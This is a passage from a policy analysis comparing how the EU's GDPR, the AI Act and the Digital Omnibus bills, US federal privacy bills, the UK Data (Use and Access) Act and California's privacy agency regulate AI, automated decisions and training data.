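Most of the visible changes came within a month of the 2023 order, well before the fine. The annulment applied only to the 2024 decision, so it did not cancel the conditions OpenAI had met to bring ChatGPT back. The order worked because it threatened OpenAI's access to a national market, and the Garante could issue it within days.

The changes improved notices, choices about data and controls on children's access. Some other measures affected the model itself. OpenAI told the Garante that it excluded websites with large amounts of personal data from training and trained its models to refuse requests for sensitive information about people. These steps reduce exposure, which is a data harm. The age checks went slightly beyond privacy, since the Garante wanted to protect children under 13 from unsuitable answers.

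The Garante's conditions did not require OpenAI to test whether ChatGPT could help with a cyberattack or a weapon, or whether it followed its developers' intentions. The Garante had no legal reason to ask about either, since neither involved personal data.

The EDPB's cybersecurity example shows this gap. A model that finds software flaws for defenders can usually find them for attackers too. The three-step test requires the developer to consider whether it needs personal data to build the tool and whether the people in the data would be treated fairly, but not who else might use the tool.

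### How the AI Act connects to data protection law

The EU dealt with such risks in a separate law, the AI Act. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include loss of human control and help with cyberattacks, whether or not the model processes personal data. The Act also regulates AI in high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Each country chooses the authorities that enforce most of the Act, and these need not be privacy regulators.

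Still, the GDPR and the AI Act are connected, starting with their legal bases, the treaty articles that give the EU the power to pass them. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers the internal market and is the usual basis for product rules. The EU also relied on Article 16, its power to legislate on data protection, for provisions that limit police use of personal data, including live facial recognition in public places. As a result, Ireland and Denmark, which have treaty opt-outs, are exempt from some of these policing rules.

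The GDPR still applies to systems covered by the AI Act. A bank can meet all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk credit software and still break the law if it has no legal basis under the GDPR for using an applicant's data. Having a legal basis does not show that the software is accurate or properly tested, as the AI Act requires.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, loosens the GDPR's general ban on processing sensitive data so that developers of high-risk AI systems can detect and correct bias. For example, a developer may need to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether its hiring software rejects more applicants from one ethnic group. Developers may use such data only where strictly necessary, and must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete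 it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing this exception as part of its amendments to both laws.

The AI Act also partly fills a gap in Article 22, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask the organisation using the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human, such as a loan officer, made the final choice.

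The GDPR and the AI Act also require overlapping assessments. Under the GDPR, an organisation must do a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, such as a bank's automated loan decisions. The AI Act adds a fundamental-rights impact assessment for public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, who could be harmed, how humans will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong.

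If the bank's data protection assessment already covers some of this, the new assessment only has to complement it. That avoids duplicate work and gives privacy staff a role in AI compliance. But the bank may have little information about how the developer built and tested the model, so it will depend on the documentation that the AI Act requires the developer to supply.

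## The EU's decision to amend AI and data protection law in two separate bills

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen the AI Act and the GDPR through a package of two bills called the Digital Omnibus. The AI bill would amend the AI Act, and the data bill would amend the GDPR and EU laws on cookies, data sharing and cyber incident reporting. Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025) described the AI bill as a set of "quick fixes" and the data bill as more complex. The AI bill became law in just over eight months, but the European Parliament was still divided over the data bill more than a year after the proposal.

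The Commission presented both bills as a way to help European businesses. Clifford Chance (2025) traces the package to a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, which warned that complex EU laws were stifling innovation and growth. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised savings at €5 billion by 2029. For the AI bill alone, the Commission estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million.

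### Why there were two bills

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) justifies amending the AI Act by citing delays in preparing to apply it. Most rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring software, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but member states were late in naming enforcement authorities, and the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

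When the Commission justified its choice of instrument, it did not explain why the AI changes needed a separate bill. It argued only that a regulation has to be amended by another regulation, which also applies to a single bill amending both laws. It had consulted on the package as a whole, and the same staff working document accompanied both bills.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) attributes the separation to the need to extend the August deadlines quickly. This is probably right, though the explanation does not come from the Commission. A difference in legal basis is a less convincing reason. The AI bill rested on the EU's power over the internal market and the data bill also relied on its power over data protection, but the AI Act had already combined the two powers in one law.

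The two bills were divided more by the laws they amended than by subject. The AI bill contained a rule on sensitive personal data, and the data bill contained rules on training AI. In February 2026, the Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion note* (2026) told member governments in the Council to discuss the GDPR's new AI provisions separately from the AI bill. By June, the title of the Council's draft data bill listed the AI Act among the laws it would amend, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

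### How the AI bill beat its deadline

Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package* warned in February that without a swift agreement, the duties for high-risk systems would apply on 2 August, except for AI in products that already had their own safety rules. A bank, for example, would have had to meet the requirements for its loan software without the standards meant to explain them. This gave even legislators who disliked parts of the bill a reason to finish it.

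The Council adopted its position on 13 March, and Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees adopted theirs five days later, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed over AI in products covered by EU safety law. They reached a deal on 7 May.

Parliament approved the text in June, and the Council followed on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the final regulation to 8 July, and the EU published it on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

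The Commission saved some time by skipping an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. That argument is hard to accept for the main change, a delay, because legislators could have compared six months with sixteen.

### What changed in the AI Act

The Commission wanted the start date of the high-risk rules to depend on when standards or other guidance became available, but the Council and Parliament preferred fixed dates. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* gives the dates in Parliament's draft report as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The final law moved the deadlines to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The draft's date delayed the rules for hiring and credit software by sixteen months, during which rejected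 applicants have to rely mainly on the GDPR for protection against a bad automated decision.

The delay did not affect the duties for developers of general-purpose models, including the rules on systemic risks. These duties already applied when the Commission made its proposal, and it did not ask to postpone them.

Legislators also added bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and on those that generate material depicting child sexual abuse, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that the Commission's proposal did not change the list of prohibited practices.

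The first ban addresses a harm that data protection law could already partly address, because a fake nude of a recognisable woman is usually personal data. But the GDPR applies mainly to whoever makes or shares the image. The new ban also covers a company that puts the software on the market, even if it never handles her photograph.

The AI bill also widened the exception that lets developers use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The exception had applied only to high-risk systems, and the Commission proposed extending it to all AI systems and models, and to the organisations that use them. In a joint opinion in January, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, asked for strict limits. The Council's position and Parliament's draft report both allowed this use only where strictly necessary.

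IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* reports a more basic objection from Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian member of the European Parliament. She argued that the change treated AI as safer than other ways of processing data and so as needing fewer safeguards, and that the GDPR would no longer be neutral between technologies. She was right that AI developers would get an exception that others lack. But developers often need sensitive data to detect bias, so refusing the exception would also have a downside for the people the GDPR protects.

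The two data protection bodies had some success on registration. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register a system in a high-risk area if they had concluded that it was not high-risk, for instance because it did only preparatory work. The EDPB and EDPS opposed this, and the Council restored the requirement in its negotiating position. Without it, outsiders would struggle to find the companies that had exempted themselves.

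### More power for the AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office gained supervision of many AI systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities would otherwise have overseen them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including artificial intelligence authority governance* describes the office's authority over these systems as exclusive, and CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that its enforcement powers also grew. The Commission estimated that the new work would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other jobs.

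There is a good case for this change, because a chatbot offered in 27 countries raises much the same safety questions in each, and few national authorities can hire enough people who know how to test one. But the Commission also wants to make the EU a global leader in AI, an aim it repeats in the same proposal. That resembles the conflict of interest critics saw in AIDA. Under the change, data protection authorities keep their GDPR powers over these systems.

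EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, complained in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) that the EU had weakened the AI Act before its key safeguards fully applied. An industry paper, *Digital Omnibus proposal* (December 2025), had already called the Commission's AI changes modest and said they left high compliance costs and legal uncertainty in place.

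### Who decides what counts as personal data

The data bill's most disputed clause would have changed the definition of personal data, which determines whether the GDPR applies. If a hospital pseudonymised patient records by replacing names with codes, kept the key, and sent the records to an AI company, they would remain personal data for the hospital. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules*, they would fall outside the GDPR for the AI company if the law forbade it to identify the patients or if identifying them would take disproportionate effort.

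The company could then train a model on the records without a legal basis, and the patients would have no GDPR rights against it. The Commission presented this as a clarification following the CJEU's recent SRB ruling. It also wanted the power to specify, through implementing acts, when pseudonymised data count as personal.

The EDPB and EDPS supported the package's general aims but opposed this clause. In their joint opinion of February 2026, they wrote that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not" (quoted in IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*). They also argued that the Commission should not decide alone which data stop being personal. EDRi (2026) warned that the law would fragment at the first step, since the same file could fall under the GDPR for one company but not for another.

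That last effect is partly intentional, because a company that can't identify anyone poses less danger to privacy. But a company's ability to identify people can change, which is a problem for AI. A developer might receive coded records it can't trace today and later buy a dataset that lets it match the records to names. By then it may already have trained and released a model.

### Legitimate interest and training data

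A new Article 88c would have stated that developers can rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they build or run AI. They would still have had to weigh that interest against people's rights. The article listed safeguards, including more transparency and an unconditional right to object.

It is unclear how much Article 88c would change. Legitimate interest is already the basis that developers rely on most often for training in the EU, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and the EDPB accepted it in principle in 2024. The German lawyers Sens and Sievers (2026) concluded that the article would essentially confirm existing law without solving companies' main problems. Agence Europe (2026) reports that the EDPB and EDPS were willing to accept the clause if legislators added safeguards.

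In *AI* (2026), the advocacy group noyb called the version that governments later approved "digital expropriation" of Europeans. That is too strong, because the clause keeps the balancing test. But a statute that names AI training as a legitimate interest would probably make it harder for a national authority to object to such training. It would also give AI developers a privilege that the GDPR gives to developers of few other technologies.

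A second clause, which attracted less attention, looks like the bigger legal change. Anyone who copies a large part of the web will collect some sensitive data, such as forum posts about depression, and the GDPR generally bans processing it. The Commission proposed an exception for developers who collect sensitive data without seeking it, provided they take measures to protect it. Without such an exception, a strict reading of the GDPR could make most large-scale training on web pages unlawful.

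### Automated decisions

The third change concerned Article 22's exception for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. The Commission proposed to let a company rely on this exception even if its staff could have made the decision themselves. The industry paper of December 2025 called on legislators to keep this change.

The car-loan applicant would lose her best argument against the bank, that it did not need to let software decide, though she could still contest the refusal afterwards. The business case is reasonable for thousands of small, routine applications. It is weaker for a job or a mortgage, where an error does more harm and a human review takes little effort relative to that harm.

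EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council's first compromise text dropped the new definition of personal data, the Commission's power to redefine pseudonymised data, and the change to Article 22.

Some objections came from outside the usual privacy groups. According to *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), a study by the European Trade Union Institute found that the data bill would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work.

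### Where the data bill stood in December 2026

Member governments took far longer to agree on the data bill than on the AI bill. In March, Austria welcomed the decision to leave the definition of personal data unchanged, while Sweden wanted to keep discussing an updated definition, according to comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). In April, the Council rejected Article 88c in its second compromise. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* presented the rejection as final, but this proved premature.

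On 21 October, EU governments agreed on a negotiating position that would make it easier to train AI on personal data. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, summed it up as more AI training and less data protection. But White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and added an amendment on pseudonymisation. The Irish minister Helen McEntee said the position would simplify the rules while keeping high standards for privacy, according to The Brussels Times. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, had complained that the Council was backing away from simplification in an earlier draft.

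Parliament had no position of its own. Its industry and civil liberties committees share the bill, and Kaljurand and Aura Salla lead the work. Tar (2026) reported in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that Kaljurand opposed changing the definition of personal data and, in July, criticised governments for failing to agree. In February, watchdog groups asked the industry committee to withdraw Salla's appointment because she had lobbied for Meta, according to Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) in *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*.

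Members of the European Parliament proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy alone, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported in early December that the talks had paused after a split in the European People's Party, Parliament's largest group. Parliament must settle its position before final negotiations with the Council can begin.

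### Did the split make the difference?

| Step | AI bill | Data bill |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 |
| Joint opinion of EDPB and EDPS | January 2026 | February 2026 |
| Council position | 13 March 2026 | 21 October 2026 |
| Committee report in Parliament | 18 March 2026 | None by early December 2026 |
| Agreement between Council and Parliament | 7 May 2026 | None by early December 2026 |
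| Entry into force | 27 July 2026 | None by early December 2026 |

The two bills started on the same day in the same institutions, so they make a better comparison than most. Separating them let the AI bill proceed without the data protection bill. If the Council had needed a single position covering both, it might not have had one until October, well after the high-risk rules had started to apply.

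The AI bill mostly changed dates and procedures, while the data bill reopened the basic terms of the GDPR, which companies and courts had used for eight years. Ermert's *Digital "Omnibus"* reports that almost all of Parliament's political groups criticised both proposals early in 2026. But the parts of the AI bill they disliked, such as the end of some registration duties, were easier to compromise on than a definition on which the whole GDPR depends.

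The deadline probably mattered most. If legislators had done nothing, the high-risk rules would have come into force without the standards to support them, so the AI bill had something close to the must-pass core of an American omnibus bill. The data bill had no such deadline, and the existing GDPR would continue if legislators did not act.

If the EU had used a single bill, the dispute over personal data might have delayed the AI changes past August. Canadians who wanted to split their country's bill feared that AIDA would delay privacy reform in the same way. Alternatively, the August deadline might have helped some GDPR changes pass, because governments that disliked Article 88c would have had to accept it or let the high-risk rules start on time. Given how divided governments still were in the spring, they would more likely have cut the disputed GDPR clauses and passed the rest. That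 might have produced nearly the same AI law by July, but the Commission would have had to start again on the GDPR.

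## AI clauses in the US federal privacy bills and the UK data bill

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and 22 states had passed their own by June 2026. Since 2022, members of Congress have written three main bills that would replace most of those state laws with a national standard. The first two initially included rules for algorithms, but the sponsors of the second removed them from that bill a week before a scheduled committee vote. The third contains little about AI. In the UK, members of the House of Lords tried to add an AI clause to a data bill against the government's wishes.

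### The algorithm rules of 2022

On 20 July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) links the vote to compromises on whether federal law should override state privacy laws and whether individuals could sue companies, two questions that had blocked earlier bills.

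Section 207 of the bill, "Civil rights and algorithms", would have banned companies from using personal data in ways that discriminate in access to goods or services on grounds such as race, sex or disability. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) notes that companies could still have used such data to test themselves for unlawful discrimination or to diversify their pool of applicants or customers. A bank could therefore have used applicants' ethnicity to check its loan software for bias, much as the EU's AI Act allows.

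The section would also have required two kinds of review. Large data holders, broadly companies with at least $250 million in revenue and data on more than five million people, would have had to assess each year any algorithms that posed a "consequential risk of harm" to individuals or groups. Each assessment would have described the algorithm's purpose, data and outputs, and the company's steps against harms such as unequal access to housing or credit. A company of any size that developed an algorithm for consequential decisions would have had to evaluate the algorithm's design and training data before release. Companies would have had to submit both reviews to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

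David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law welcomed the bill's discrimination ban and bias testing when he testified on it in June 2022. Brody (2022) called freedom from "algorithmic bias, digital redlining, and pervasive surveillance" part of racial justice.

These rules improved on AIDA's by counting harm to groups. They also put a duty on the firm that wrote the loan software as well as on the bank. But they applied only to algorithms that used personal data to make or support decisions. The bill excluded publicly available information, so the rules mostly did not cover a model trained on public web pages. The bill also excluded data that employers collect from job applicants, which probably left out much of the software that screens résumés.

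The House never voted on the bill. Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it would weaken the privacy protections Californians already had, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. Neither objection concerned the algorithm rules, which had gone through the House committee with support from almost every member of both parties. The House committee did not formally report the bill until 30 December, according to the date on the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), and the bill expired with that Congress a few days later.

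### A right to refuse the algorithm

Cantwell and the Republican chair of the House committee, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, published a new draft bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, in April 2024. It kept the civil rights section and added an opt-out. A company that used an algorithm to make or facilitate a consequential decision about someone would have had to tell that person and let them opt out of its use. Consequential decisions included those about housing, jobs, education, health care, insurance and credit.

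This right would have been stronger than the GDPR's for a car-loan applicant in two ways. She could have used it before the bank decided, and it would have applied even when software only helped a loan officer decide. It would not have entitled her to a loan, and a bank's human reviewers may be as biased as its software.

In testimony on the draft, Brody listed the opt-out among its "key improvements" over the 2022 bill, along with a ban on forcing people with discrimination claims into private arbitration.

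A subcommittee approved a revised draft in May. On 20 June, a week before the full committee was to debate and vote on the bill, its leaders released a third draft without the section on civil rights and algorithms. According to Axios' *What's changed in the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024), this draft dropped both the discrimination ban and the algorithm reviews. The law firm Akin reports in *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* (2024) that it also dropped the opt-out from consequential decisions.

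The sponsors presumably made these cuts to win Republican votes, but they lost other support almost at once. Bloomberg Law's *AI Audit Removal From Bill Draft Sparks Civil Rights Worries* (2024) reports that 56 civil rights and internet groups, led in part by the American Civil Liberties Union, sent a letter asking the committee to restore the provisions or at least postpone the session. The National Consumer Law Center (2024) called the new draft "worse than no bill", though it also objected that the bill would override state consumer laws and exempt credit bureaus and debt collectors.

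### Why the committee cancelled its session

On 27 June, a Republican aide called off the House committee's markup of the American Privacy Rights Act five minutes before it was due to start, according to IAPP's *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain*. The committee never rescheduled the markup, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Accounts of the reason differ. TechTarget's *Data privacy legislation delayed as backlash grows* cites "intense criticism from civil liberties groups", and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights said in a press release headline that the committee's leaders had heeded civil rights leaders. Akin points to Republican opposition to private lawsuits. The committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, blamed interference by House Republican leaders.

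The timing supports Akin and Pallone's explanation. The civil rights groups' letter became public on 25 June. Hunton's *House Committee Postpones Markup Amid New Privacy Bill Updates* reports that committee members formally introduced the bill that same day, without restoring the deleted rules. If the letter had persuaded them to wait, they could have said so during the next two days. A cancellation five minutes before the start looks more like a failure to settle a dispute inside the majority party.

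Still, the algorithm rules and the older disputes were connected causes. Advocacy groups had been willing to give up some state protections in exchange for strong federal ones. In *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*, Fitzgerald (2026) says that her organisation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), disagreed with parts of both bills' override of state law but supported the bills because it thought their rules were largely stronger than the states' rules. Removing the discrimination ban and the algorithm reviews while keeping the override made that exchange much worse for such groups.

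The deletion also did little to win over opponents, even though the sponsors had given up something their allies valued. The June draft still allowed private lawsuits, which opponents disliked most, so Republicans who had objected to them continued to object.

### The Republican privacy bill of 2026

The next attempt, the SECURE Data Act, had only Republican sponsors. John Joyce, who had led a working group on privacy, introduced it on 21 April 2026 with eight other Republicans (U.S. House of Representatives, *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act*, 2026).

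The bill would let people see, correct and delete their data. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), they could also opt out of profiling used to make decisions with a legal effect. This opt-out is the closest the bill comes to an AI rule. The table compares the bill with the earlier ones, all of which would also have overridden state privacy laws to some extent.

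| Bill | Algorithm reviews | Opt-out from algorithmic decisions | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act, July 2022 | Yes | No | Yes, with limits |
| American Privacy Rights Act, April 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American Privacy Rights Act, June 2024 | No | No | Yes |
| SECURE Data Act, April 2026 | No | Yes, from some profiling | No |

Fitzgerald points out that 19 of the 22 state privacy laws require companies to assess risky data processing, while the SECURE Data Act does not. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the Act, but they would first have to notify a company and give it 45 days to fix the problem. A person could not sue a company for ignoring their opt-out request. Fitzgerald argues that a bill built on individual rights needs private lawsuits more than most bills do, because government agencies usually pursue patterns of misconduct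 rather than single complaints.

Supporters emphasise uniformity. In its *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce says that the current patchwork confuses consumers and imposes significant compliance costs on business, and that more than 2,500 state legislators from both parties have voted for similar rules. Fitzgerald replies that technology companies drafted the model for those state laws and lobbied for it, so its spread shows their influence more than its quality. Both claims can be true, but even a sound state model wouldn't explain why the federal bill should drop the assessments that most versions of the model contain.

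### Would a privacy law override state AI rules?

The SECURE Data Act would displace any state law that "relates to" its provisions. In *SECURE Data Act*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan and Botero expect this wording to override state consumer privacy laws and data broker registries, and possibly some laws on particular sectors. Fitzgerald's list of affected laws is much longer and includes California's rules on automated decisions and Colorado's AI act.

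EPIC's broad reading of the override is plausible for California, though EPIC opposes the bill and so has a reason to read it that way. California's rules on automated decisions come from a state privacy statute and overlap heavily with the federal opt-out from profiling. The effect on Colorado's act is less clear. It regulates the technology used in decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, and a court might or might not find that this relates to profiling. State laws on the safety of frontier models would probably survive, because the bill has no provisions on that subject.

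Republicans have mostly tried to override state AI laws separately from privacy legislation. In 2025 the House put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws into a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That autumn House leaders considered attaching a new version to the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Congress could hardly avoid passing either bill, but neither included the moratorium when it became law.

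President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the order singled out Colorado's act as "excessive State regulation", and the Justice Department later joined an AI developer's lawsuit against it. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress. According to *Federal AI preemption sounds simple*, in the newsletter lawsnap, the administration asked Congress in March 2026 for a national standard that would override most state regulation of AI development but leave consumer protection, fraud and child safety to the states.

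A draft AI bill followed on 4 June, the day after the hearing on the SECURE Data Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who also sponsors that act, wrote the draft with the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

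None of these proposals combines a full set of privacy rules with an explicit override of state AI laws. But the SECURE Data Act's general wording could override some of those laws. It might weaken state rules on hiring and loan software more than the AI draft would, since those rules mostly govern how companies use AI, not how they develop it.

The civil rights provisions deleted in 2024 also have a successor outside privacy law. In December 2025, Yvette Clarke, a Democrat from New York, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) "to establish protections for individual rights with respect to computational algorithms". It had little chance of passing because Republicans controlled both chambers.

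### Congress at the end of 2026

LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) shows the SECURE Data Act still pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Some Republicans also had doubts about the bill. At the June hearing, Kat Cammack of Florida said companies should need "a blatant opt-in" before sharing people's data, but the bill mostly relies on people opting out.

The AI bills moved somewhat further. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and accept outside audits.

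By then the debate had turned to dangers that privacy law barely covers. Three senators from both parties were discussing a safety bill, largely because a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic warned that self-improving models could lead to human extinction (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

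Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to the same group's *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Bills that have not passed before the new Congress meets in January will expire. Pallone called the SECURE Data Act's override of state law "sweeping", so a Democratic committee is unlikely to revive the bill unchanged. The committee could return to the algorithm rules of 2022, but it would still need a version that President Trump would sign.

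### How the UK loosened its rules on automated decisions

The UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, in its own law after leaving the EU. Conservative governments tried to reform it with two bills, the second of which failed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The new Labour government introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill in the House of Lords in October 2024, and it became law on 19 June 2025.

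The Act replaces Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. A company no longer needs one of the three grounds in Article 22 to let software alone make a significant decision. It can rely on almost any legal basis in data protection law, including its legitimate interests. The main basis it cannot use is a new list of "recognised" legitimate interests, such as preventing crime, which do not require the usual balancing test.

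Under the UK data bill, a British bank that refuses car loans automatically no longer has to argue that automation is necessary. It must still tell the applicant about the decision, who largely keeps the safeguards she had under Article 22. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to loosen the contract exception was more modest.

The rule for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, remains close to the old one. The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", a test the EU has left mostly to guidance. That should make it harder for a bank to avoid the rules by having an employee approve every score. But ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so a later government could weaken the test without a new act.

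It is also uncertain whether a credit agency's score can itself count as a decision in the UK. The EU court's SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit, so British courts may consider it but need not follow it. The new articles took effect in February 2026.

### The Lords' fight over copyright

These changes caused much less trouble than AI and copyright, which the government had not put in the bill. In December 2024 it opened a consultation on the subject. Its preferred option was to let developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, with some transparency about what they had used. Many musicians, writers and film-makers saw this as giving their work away.

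Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, responded with amendments to the data bill that would have made AI developers follow UK copyright law and disclose which works they had used. She argued mainly that novelists can't enforce their copyright if they have no way to learn that a developer copied their books. Ministers answered that they should not legislate on one part of the problem before they had studied the consultation responses.

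The elected Commons normally prevails when it disagrees with the unelected Lords, but both must agree on a final text. The two houses sent the bill back and forth, and peers changed the wording of the transparency clause each time.

| Vote in the Lords | Result | Response of the Commons |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2025 | 145–126 for the first amendments | Removed them in committee in March |
| 12 May | 272–125 for a transparency clause | Rejected it 297–168 on 14 May |
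| 19 May | 287–118 for a new version | Rejected it 195–124 on 22 May |
| 2 June | 242–116 for a new version | Rejected it the next day |
| 4 June | 221–116 for a new version | Rejected it on 10 June |

In the May dispute, the Commons invoked its privilege over public spending, arguing that enforcing a transparency regime would cost money. By convention, peers do not insist on an amendment once the Commons has invoked this privilege, which is one reason they kept writing new ones. Hundreds of artists, including Elton John and Paul McCartney, backed the campaign.

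Peers gave way on 11 June after five weeks of deadlock. The Act contains no transparency duty for AI developers. It required the government to publish a progress statement within six months, and an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyrighted works in AI development within nine months. Ministers had originally offered the assessment and report within twelve months. The campaign won earlier deadlines and more reporting, and attracted a great deal of publicity.

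### After the Act

The UK government published its progress statement in December 2025. Among people who answered the consultation's online questionnaire, only 3% supported the government's preferred option, while 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case. These figures made the original plan hard to defend, though they do not measure public opinion, because respondents chose to take part and the creative industries had organised well.

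The government published the assessment and report in March 2026. It dropped its preference for an exception with an opt-out but did not propose a transparency law in its place. Kidron's opponents had argued in 2025 that her clause was premature. Nine months later, copyright owners had still not received the information she wanted developers to disclose.

The dispute might have been better handled in a separate AI bill, but the government had not published one by the end of 2025, despite promising in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful AI models. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced his own bill in March 2025 to create an AI authority, though such bills rarely become law without government support. With no government AI bill to amend, Kidron proposed her amendments to the data bill, which was already before the Lords and broad enough to include them.

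### What removing or adding a clause cost

The US sponsors lost more by removing AI clauses from their bill than the British government did by resisting one. The US bill depended on an agreement between the two parties, and each group of supporters had accepted provisions it disliked. Once the sponsors removed the algorithm rules, civil rights groups no longer had enough reason to accept the override of state law. The British government had a large majority in the Commons and could wait for the Lords to yield.

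The UK delay was also short. The whole bill took less than eight months, and the Lords gave way about five weeks after its third reading in the Commons on 7 May. Canada's Bill C-27 took longer than that to reach its first committee meeting. A late amendment on AI would have been a much greater danger to the UK bill under a government without a majority, which might have had to accept Kidron's clause or lose the data reforms.

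Adding AI to a data bill does not always cause a dispute. Another peer, the Conservative Charlotte Owen, had campaigned for a law against making sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without their consent. The government agreed to use the same data bill to make it an offence to create such images or ask someone else to create them. The offence concerned AI as directly as Kidron's clause did, but ministers wanted it, and it became section 138 of the Act.

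## California's automated decision rules and its privacy agency

California adopted rules on algorithms without passing an AI bill, while Congress kept removing such rules from its privacy bills. In November 2020, California voters approved Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act, which strengthened the state's existing privacy law and created the California Privacy Protection Agency to write and enforce the detailed rules. According to EPIC's *California's Proposition 24*, the governor, the attorney general and other state officials choose the agency's five board members for their expertise in privacy, technology and consumer rights.

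Proposition 24 required the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules on "access and opt-out rights" for businesses' use of automated decision-making technology, including profiling. Companies answering an access request would have to include "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency reprinted this instruction in an early draft of the rules. Proposition 24 also required the agency to mandate risk assessments when the use of personal data poses a significant risk to people's privacy or security.

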